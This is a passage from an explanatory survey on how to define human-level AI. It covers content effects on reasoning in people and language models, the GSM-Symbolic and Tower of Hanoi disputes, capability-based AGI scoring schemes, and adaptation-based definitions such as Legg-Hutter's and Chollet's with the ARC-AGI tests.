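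In *Functional Specificity for High-Level Linguistic Processing in the Human Brain*, Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher (2011) located each participant's language areas and found that these areas responded strongly to sentences but little to arithmetic or music. Similarly, studies of brain damage show that some people who have lost most of their grammar can still calculate.

So fluent language is weak evidence of logical ability, at least in people. The brain scans don't show that the areas active during logic problems apply formal rules, since imagining situations could activate them too. The scans also don't rule out that a network trained on text can learn logic, and such a network might use separate mechanisms for language and logic or one mechanism for both.

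### Content effects in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might share people's habits of reasoning. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that they do. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues published a version with more models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and tested people on the same problems.

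The easiest task was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and language models nearly always gave the logical answer, even when it was absurd. With syllogisms, both were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable.

In the card task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. People did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on abstract ones. Large models generally did better than people, and also did better on realistic rules than on abstract ones. When people made mistakes, they tended to choose the two cards the rule mentioned, while models' mistakes more often included a card the rule didn't apply to, such as the K.

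Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or they may have learned to rely on content for the same reason people do, because most of what they encounter is believable and content is therefore a useful guide. In some cases, getting a large model to write out its steps made it rely more on logic. Moving from intuitive answers to more careful ones therefore does not require a separate logical component.

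These models are now old. In 2026 SemEval, a series of shared tests for language technology, included a task on separating logical form from content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the task's English data as 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. Results depended heavily on method. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that a small model with 4 billion parameters was still poor at syllogisms and strongly affected by belief. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a somewhat larger model on arguments that used abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96.34% accuracy with only a small content effect.

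Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score by limiting the language model's role. Their system used the model to help identify the form of each argument, then looked that form up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Explicit rules handled the deduction, as in AlphaGeometry, but the system still needed the language model to recognise the form of arguments written in ordinary English.

### Matching patterns in school arithmetic

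The argument over whether language models reason or only match patterns became especially heated after two papers from Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, as one would expect if the models had seen the originals in training. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%.

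The drops were much larger when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63% on problems of this type. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was not formal and was mostly pattern matching.

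The evidence from changing the names and numbers in problems is weak. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Desi Ivanova and colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, used Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as a case study. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the drops in performance are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers, which models handle less well, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of those eight. Some of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore probably arithmetic errors, although with only 100 original problems, the tests could easily miss a small real drop.

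The kiwi problems don't test formal reasoning. o1-mini's arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly treated the size of the kiwis as relevant. Bar-Hillel raised this problem of relevance against McCarthy in 1958.

Some of these remarks may also be ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its problems with irrelevant remarks, so the researchers generated 945 similar ones. Accuracy again fell sharply. When they kept only the 117 problems whose added remark another model, GPT-5.5, had classified as irrelevant, the drop shrank to between zero and two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

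The researchers conclude that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, one of the original models, so the difference seems to come more from the questions than from the models. The filter may also have been too strict. It excluded a remark that the items had been on sale at another price last month, which a careful person would probably ignore. The retest weakens the case for pattern matching, but it doesn't show that models handle irrelevant facts as well as people do.

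### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), Apple's second paper, used puzzles to test longer chains of reasoning. The models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, write out long reasoning before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

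The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues thought current methods might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the model Claude Opus, replied to Apple's paper within days. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. In the Tower of Hanoi, the full list of moves for large stacks would exceed the models' output limits, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution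 for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one. The trial was small, however, and such programs are common in textbooks.

Lawsen was right that some cases of the river-crossing puzzle were impossible, and the revised Apple paper leaves them out. But Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument about output limits. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves, long before they reached their output limit. They also failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

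A sudden collapse in accuracy need not mean that reasoning has failed. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the five-disk puzzle without error about 73% of the time, but the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, only about 8% of the time. Many people would also make a mistake in a sequence that long. Accumulated errors don't explain the failures on the short river puzzle, which Shojaee and colleagues suggest may be rarer in training data.

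The idea of a fundamental barrier has been harder to defend since Lean accepted OpenAI's long Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that AI systems can complete very long chains of formal steps. A model working alone might still make mistakes, since it would lack a proof checker to catch the sort of slip that ruins a list of moves.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers still lack good enough ways to measure machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and recommends adapting methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. As a caution, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. Apple's tests took the right general approach, because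 changing a problem's surface details can expose that kind of trick. The disputes show that researchers need to check test questions as carefully as the answers.

### Applying the standard evenly

Not reasoning formally would show that a model is not intelligent only if everything intelligent reasons formally. By that standard, most people would not count as intelligent, including 123 of Wason's 128 students and many of the mathematicians. A weaker standard, that an intelligent reasoner's judgement of an argument shouldn't depend on its subject, would still exclude most of the people who judged the cigarette arguments.

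Researchers who test only machines easily forget that people also depart from formal logic. Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that the answers of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names in a problem changed, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. Lampinen and colleagues tested both people and models, and suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both.

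The best reply is that people can learn formal methods and know when to use them. Someone who fails the card task can take a logic course, write out the cases and see why the 7 card matters. People invented proofs, and later proof checkers, because they knew their unaided judgement was unreliable. The experiments give this reply some support, since people with more mathematical education and people who think for longer both tend to do better on the card task. Still, Wason's explanations helped very few of his participants, and judging by the mathematicians' scores, people often fail to apply methods they know. The reply works best for people who have time, paper and some reason to distrust their first answer.

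The syllogism systems show that language models can also learn formal methods. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools, which they compare to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model can do unaided. But people normally do formal reasoning on paper, so a fair comparison with human intelligence would allow aids to both people and models, or to neither.

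It is harder to establish whether models know when to use a formal method. In the syllogism test, engineers chose to use a table of valid forms, and Lawsen himself asked for a program. Agents built on current models often decide for themselves to run a program, but none of these experiments measured how well they judge when they need one.

A definition of human-level AI therefore has no good reason to require a machine's ordinary thinking to follow formal rules. It could reasonably require the machine to be able to learn an explicit method, follow it with the aids people use, and recognise when a guess isn't good enough. For a typical adult, that might mean checking a bill or following the instructions on a tax form.

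## Definitions by cognitive capacities

In a capacity definition, formal reasoning is one item on a list of mental abilities, and its importance depends on the number of other items and how the scores are combined. The most detailed example is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. It takes most of its list from psychologists' research on intelligence tests. Deduction is worth 2% of the total score and mathematics 10%.

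### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained it by proposing a general factor, g, that contributes to performance on every test.

Factor analysis is a method for finding such factors in a table of correlations. Each test has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If g were the only thing two tests had in common, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a general-knowledge quiz with a loading of 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56. If the correlation is 0.75 instead, the tests share something besides g, perhaps how much a person has read, and the analyst adds another factor for it.

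Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of about a century of this work. It arranges abilities in three levels. The top level is g, the middle level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge and processing speed, and the bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities such as induction and spatial scanning. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

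Formal reasoning belongs mainly to two of the broad abilities, fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as a new kind of logic puzzle, without relying on learned methods. Quantitative knowledge is the mathematics a person has learned, such as how to integrate by parts. Deduction is one of the narrow abilities within fluid reasoning, so it is at the bottom of the hierarchy, whereas a logicist would have put it at the top. This position understates deduction's importance a little, because people's scores on tests of fluid reasoning strongly predict their scores on other tests.

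Factor analysis can only find abilities that vary between people. If every adult can recognise a cup, a test of recognising cups gives everyone the same score and produces no factor. A list of abilities based only on factor analysis could therefore omit something that all people can do and a machine can't.

### The ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* scores systems on ten cognitive domains, each worth 10%. Most of the domains are close to broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. A system that scores 100% matches a well-educated adult and counts as AGI. Physical skills and economic value don't affect the score. The paper reports scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

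| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
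| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
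| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many items have pass marks, so GPT-4's zero for reasoning doesn't mean it got every reasoning problem wrong. The zeros for memory storage are more serious, because neither model could learn something in one conversation and reliably use it in another a week later.

### How much formal reasoning counts

Each of the five areas of mathematics is worth 2 percentage points, one for basic skill and one for proficiency. A model can earn both points for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, the school test that Apple's researchers altered for their experiments. Proficiency in algebra and geometry means solving problems from school competitions. Proficiency in probability means doing undergraduate calculations, and proficiency in calculus extends to functions of several variables. The sample questions have short answers, and none requires a proof. GPT-5 already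 has all 10 points, so a system that can prove OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations can't score higher in mathematics.

In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth 2%, induction 4%, theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) 2%, planning 1% and adaptation 1%. A model earns the points for deduction if it reaches human-level accuracy, 86%, on a set of logic questions called LogiQA 2.0. One sample question, slightly reworded, is about a man called Mark:

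> Last night Mark either went to the gym or visited his teacher.
> If he drove, he didn't go to the gym.
> He would visit his teacher only if they had an appointment, and they had none.

Mark had no appointment, so he didn't visit his teacher. He must therefore have gone to the gym, which means he didn't drive. Each step follows by an explicit rule, so this is formal reasoning in the strict sense, but there are only three steps.

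The other items require different skills. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, in which a person works out which pattern is missing from a grid. In the adaptation test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning, and is told only whether each choice was right.

Formal reasoning in the strict sense makes up 2% of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, or 12% if all the mathematics counts. The paper justifies the low weight on the grounds that people who reason well usually do well at other mental tasks too, but machines may not. It weights every domain equally because nobody knows which ones matter most in AI systems. GPT-5's results support this caution, since it got full marks for deduction and mathematics but nothing for memory storage, which would be a very unusual combination in a person.

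The bar for human level is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require a score at or above the 90th percentile. The suggested standard in science and history is the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams, which roughly the best fifth of candidates get. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain. It gives no human scores for the complete set of tests, but probably very few people would get 100%. A historian who has forgotten all her calculus, for example, would lose two points.

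The definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but noted that some proposed dimensions had not been evaluated directly, so a total score for Astra would involve guesswork. Astra would probably gain the point for adaptation that GPT-5 missed, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

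### Combining the scores

A system that was perfect at mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning but scored zero on everything else would total 20%, less than GPT-4's 27%, even though GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning. The example is artificial, because a system that couldn't read would be unable to take the tests. A system that could do only mathematics and deduction would score 12%.

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage averages 90%, which sounds close to human level. *A Definition of AGI* uses almost the same example to warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

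Fourati thinks this warning doesn't go far enough and proposes replacing the average. The alternatives all come from one formula. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, the generalised mean is

> Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The table gives the results for a system with 100% in nine domains and a lower score for memory storage.

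| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 10% | Storage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 79% | 93% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Each rule reflects an assumption about how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With the average, ten extra points for mathematics make up for ten points lost on memory. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores more heavily. With the minimum, no ability can make up for any other, so only progress in the weakest domain raises the overall score.

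Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (Fourati's figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published one). In the calculation, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% when the true value is 0%. A floor of one hundredth would have given about 39%, and a floor of one billionth about 8%. There is no principled way to choose between these floors, so the 16% is not very informative about GPT-5. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on a hard reasoning benchmark, but the two percentages measure different things, and their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

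People with severe impairments are a useful test of these rules. A profoundly deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing, so using the minimum score would put their intelligence near zero, which is plainly wrong. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. An average is a sensible measure of Molaison's intelligence, but a rule that penalises gaps better reflects whether he could manage alone.

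All four rules give 100% only when every domain is at 100%, so the choice between them doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under this definition. It does change how far other systems seem to be from AGI, which matters to anyone who predicts a date by extending a line from 27% through 57%.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues published a different list in March 2026. They argued that earlier proposals didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked good comparisons with people. Their framework has eight basic faculties:

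- perception
- generation (producing speech, text and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Burnell and colleagues don't treat mathematics as a separate domain. Deduction is one of their five kinds of reasoning, along with induction, abduction, analogy and calculation. If the five kinds counted equally, and the ten faculties did too, deduction would again be worth 2% of the total. But Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total, and they leave open how to combine the scores within a faculty.

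Metacognition includes noticing one's own errors and judging how likely an answer is to be right. A reasoner needs these skills to know when to use a formal method. *A Definition of AGI* has no domain for metacognition, although it assigns 4% of the total score to not making things up.

The method has three stages. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions are private, so the system can't have seen them, and an independent party checks the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty.

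The framework is so far only a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with invented systems. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced the framework along with a competition to create the missing tests.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample, but this is a much harder standard than being a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true proportion is higher, but still far below half. Most people therefore fall below the median on at least one faculty, which would count as a significant weakness in an AI system.

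The framework is also inconsistent about reasoning. Burnell and colleagues define abilities by results, but they exclude automatic pattern matching from reasoning, and a tester can't reliably detect pattern matching from answers alone.

### Matching abilities to jobs

A profile of abilities is more useful if it predicts what a system can do at work. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to make such predictions. It uses 18 capabilities in four families: memory, executive control, understanding objects and space, and social and communicative skills. Neither reasoning nor mathematics is a family of its own.

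Prunty and colleagues had a language model rate how much of each capability the questions in existing AI benchmarks require, from 0 (none) to 5 (more than most people have), following written descriptions of the levels. If a system usually succeeds on questions that need level 2 of working memory and fails on those that need level 4, its own level is probably around 3. This estimate is more informative than a score of 85%, because the score depends on how many hard questions the benchmark contains.

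They profiled six AI systems in this way and asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability was for their work. Combining these profiles with the employees' answers gives a score for how well each system suits each task. The systems' profiles varied more across capabilities than across model families, while the demands of different workplace activities were fairly similar.

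The employees rated importance, not the minimum level they needed, so the scores can't establish that a system is good enough for a job. A system could do well overall and still lack something essential, as with the 90% average. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide what to try first, and then running a trial at work.

### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists can interpret a person's test score because researchers have studied how such scores relate to other abilities in people. The same score may mean something else in a machine. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 full marks for working memory with text. One of the paper's tests is to repeat a short list of words and numbers, which is a good test of working memory in people because they have to hold the list in their heads. A language model still has the list in its input, so repeating it is closer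 to copying from a page.

Prunty and colleagues make a similar point about theory of mind. A model may solve a standard puzzle about what someone else believes because it has seen many like it, but fail in a new situation.

One reply is that *A Definition of AGI* relies on such inferences less than an ordinary IQ test does, because it tests many narrow abilities directly. A model gets no credit for memory just because it reasons well. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using CHC theory. Psychologists grouped abilities into these domains because of how those abilities correlate across people. If the correlations don't hold for machines, the domains are still a sensible checklist of what people can do, but there is no special reason to treat them as the parts of a machine's intelligence.

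A more practical problem is that models may have seen the test questions before. Many of the suggested tests are public, and so are the sample questions taken from published exams. One task is to watch a whole film, such as *Star Wars* or *Wicked*, and answer questions about it, but a model could answer some of the questions from plot summaries. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording questions or using similar new ones, and it treats most datasets as evidence about an ability, not as conclusive proof. Its test of induction already uses private questions, and it would be safer to use them in every test, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

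### Whether the weights matter

Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that equal weights are only one possible choice. If mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning each counted for 25% and the other eight domains split the rest equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 68%, and the system that is perfect at mathematics and reasoning would get 50% instead of 20%. If memory storage counted for 28% and every other domain for 8%, GPT-5's total would fall to 46%.

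How a list divides abilities also affects their weights. *A Definition of AGI* weights its domains equally and has three for memory and one for mathematics, so memory counts three times as much. A list that merged memory storage and retrieval, or separated geometry from algebra, would produce different totals even with equal weights.

The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends less on the choice of weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain, so its total is higher under any weighting that gives some weight to a domain where it improved. Differences between domains are also more informative than the total, which is a good reason to publish the score for each domain.

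### Whether people are the right model

Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities will be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities that people lack. For example, some AI systems can already sense distances with laser pulses.

Machines can also get the same result by other means. A model that can't store new memories may keep a whole project in a very long input, or search through saved notes. *A Definition of AGI* calls such methods "capability contortions" and argues that they hide the underlying weakness. Long inputs require a lot of computation, and they don't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people also keep notes, and doing so doesn't disqualify them from general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people equivalent tools. They recognise that this can invalidate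 particular tests, since a system that looks up a historical date isn't remembering it.

It is fairer to judge these methods by how well they work than by their mechanism. A system with notes has the ability that matters if it can learn a client's preferences in March and apply them without prompting in September, but not if it fails because it wrote down the wrong things or didn't check its notes.

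The list of human faculties is easier to defend as a definition of human-level AI than as a definition of intelligence, because a test of whether a machine can do what people can do has to start from what people can do. Burnell and colleagues also hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can perform. They say this still needs empirical work.

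### Whether AI systems have a general factor

If AI systems had something like g, a few test scores would predict the rest, and a high score in mathematics would be good evidence of ability in other areas. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. A single number is a good summary if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. The index doesn't prove that they do, because any set of scores can be combined into one number.

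There is some evidence that the abilities of AI systems vary together. *A Definition of AGI* cites 2024 studies that found many of these abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used to train the systems. But this suggests that the abilities could improve together without a general ability behind them. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a newer model may be better at both mathematics and speech recognition because its developers had more computing power and worked on both. To tell whether there is also a general ability, researchers would have to compare models of about the same size and date, and check whether those that are better at one thing are still better at others.

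A general factor describes how models compare with one another, so even if it is strong, a model's abilities can be uneven by human standards. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, as a general factor would predict, but its scores range from zero for memory storage to full marks for mathematics. A model that is better than others at proving theorems may also be better at most other tasks and still be unable to remember what a user told it the day before.

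## Definitions by learning and adaptation

GPT-5's profile shows what the model could do in 2025, but gives little indication of how it would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for. Under an adaptation definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns to deal with something new, so a machine with few skills may be more intelligent than one with many if it acquires skills faster. Sample efficiency, a closely related term, describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who can drive safely after 20 lessons has better sample efficiency than someone who needs 60.

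### Universal intelligence

After reviewing psychologists' definitions, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's intelligence is

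> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
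- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

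Suppose there are only two environments. In the switching game, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time. In the proof game, it earns rewards by proving theorems. If the shortest descriptions take 3 bits and 10 bits, the weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. (Realistic descriptions would be longer.)

| Agent | Reward in switching game | Reward in proof game | Υ |
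|---|---|---|---|
| Presses buttons at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Learns simple patterns | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Perfect theorem prover that always presses the same button | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |

The theorem prover scores lower than random button-pressing. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program because it can only play chess. Formal reasoning could still help a more flexible agent deduce what each action would lead to, once it has a hypothesis about its environment. But it has to get that hypothesis from its observations by induction.

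The result depends heavily on the reference machine. On a computer with the rules of logic built in, the proof game might take 3 bits and the switching game 10. The prover would then score 0.125 and the pattern learner about 0.0009. Legg and Hutter admit they have no elegant solution, though they expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A tester could estimate Υ by generating environments at random. AGI Society describes a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that takes roughly this approach and allows for agents that work at different speeds.

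The biggest gap in Legg and Hutter's scale, as a definition of human-level AI, is that it doesn't include a human score. Legg and Hutter don't know what a person would score, and suggest it may not be much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing the human senses. Other critics reject the scale's weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using Occam's razor to motivate the measure at all.

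### Adapting with limited resources

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which is purely theoretical. It considers every computable environment and every possible future before each action, which no real machine could do. Pei Wang makes such limits central to his definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has finite computing power, must respond in time, and may face tasks that its designer did not foresee. A program that runs through a complete, predetermined method isn't intelligent by this standard, however hard the problem.

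Wang still uses explicit rules. In his reasoning program, NARS, each belief has a measure of the evidence for it. If a reduced train service ran in four of the last five strikes, the belief that strikes leave a reduced service has a frequency of 4/5, or 0.8. With the usual setting, its confidence is 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83, and more cases would raise the confidence. The rules can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, since the next strike may stop every train. This isn't formal reasoning in the strict sense for that reason.

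Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptation, and in 2025 described AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist has to choose what to investigate, form hypotheses, deduce what each one predicts and design experiments that could disprove them. A machine that proves the conjectures people give it does only part of this job. But a scientist is a demanding standard for "human-level", because most adults have never designed an experiment.

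### Chollet's definition

The adaptation definition with the most influence on testing comes from François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills:

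> I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill required at a task and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. P stands for priors, the share of the solution's information that the system had at the start. E stands for experience, the relevant new information it received in training, measured on the same scale. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system could get neither from its starting state nor from the simplest program that handled the training cases.

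Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet therefore disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. In his view, the shortest rule that fits past cases may discard information needed for future ones.

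Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.1, but one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent at that task. A theorem prover that learned to work in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics from a few sample proofs would score well, while one whose designers built in a complete method would score about zero, because it would not need to generalise.

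Chollet also rejects a universal scale. All methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem, so a learner can only be good at some range of problems. For example, people are close to optimal at finding the shortest round trip through a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. He therefore restricts the measure to tasks that matter to people and uses people as the standard.

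The definition leaves out some of what most people would call intelligence. An experienced doctor who has become slow to learn new techniques may still make excellent diagnoses. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one.

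### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's formula uses the same kind of uncomputable complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so he designed a set of puzzles as a practical test. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the second grid of each pair shows a red shape from the first grid moved until it touches a blue shape. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell of the output right. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols and assume only knowledge that Chollet considers inborn in humans, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

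The organisation ARC Prize now runs the tests. The human figures in the table come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest version of the tests. The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Task | Human result | Early AI result | Best by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from examples | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% in 2020 | 98.5% |
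| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer and combine several rules | At least two people solved each puzzle | 3% for OpenAI's o3 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.5% | 100%, in an adapted setup |

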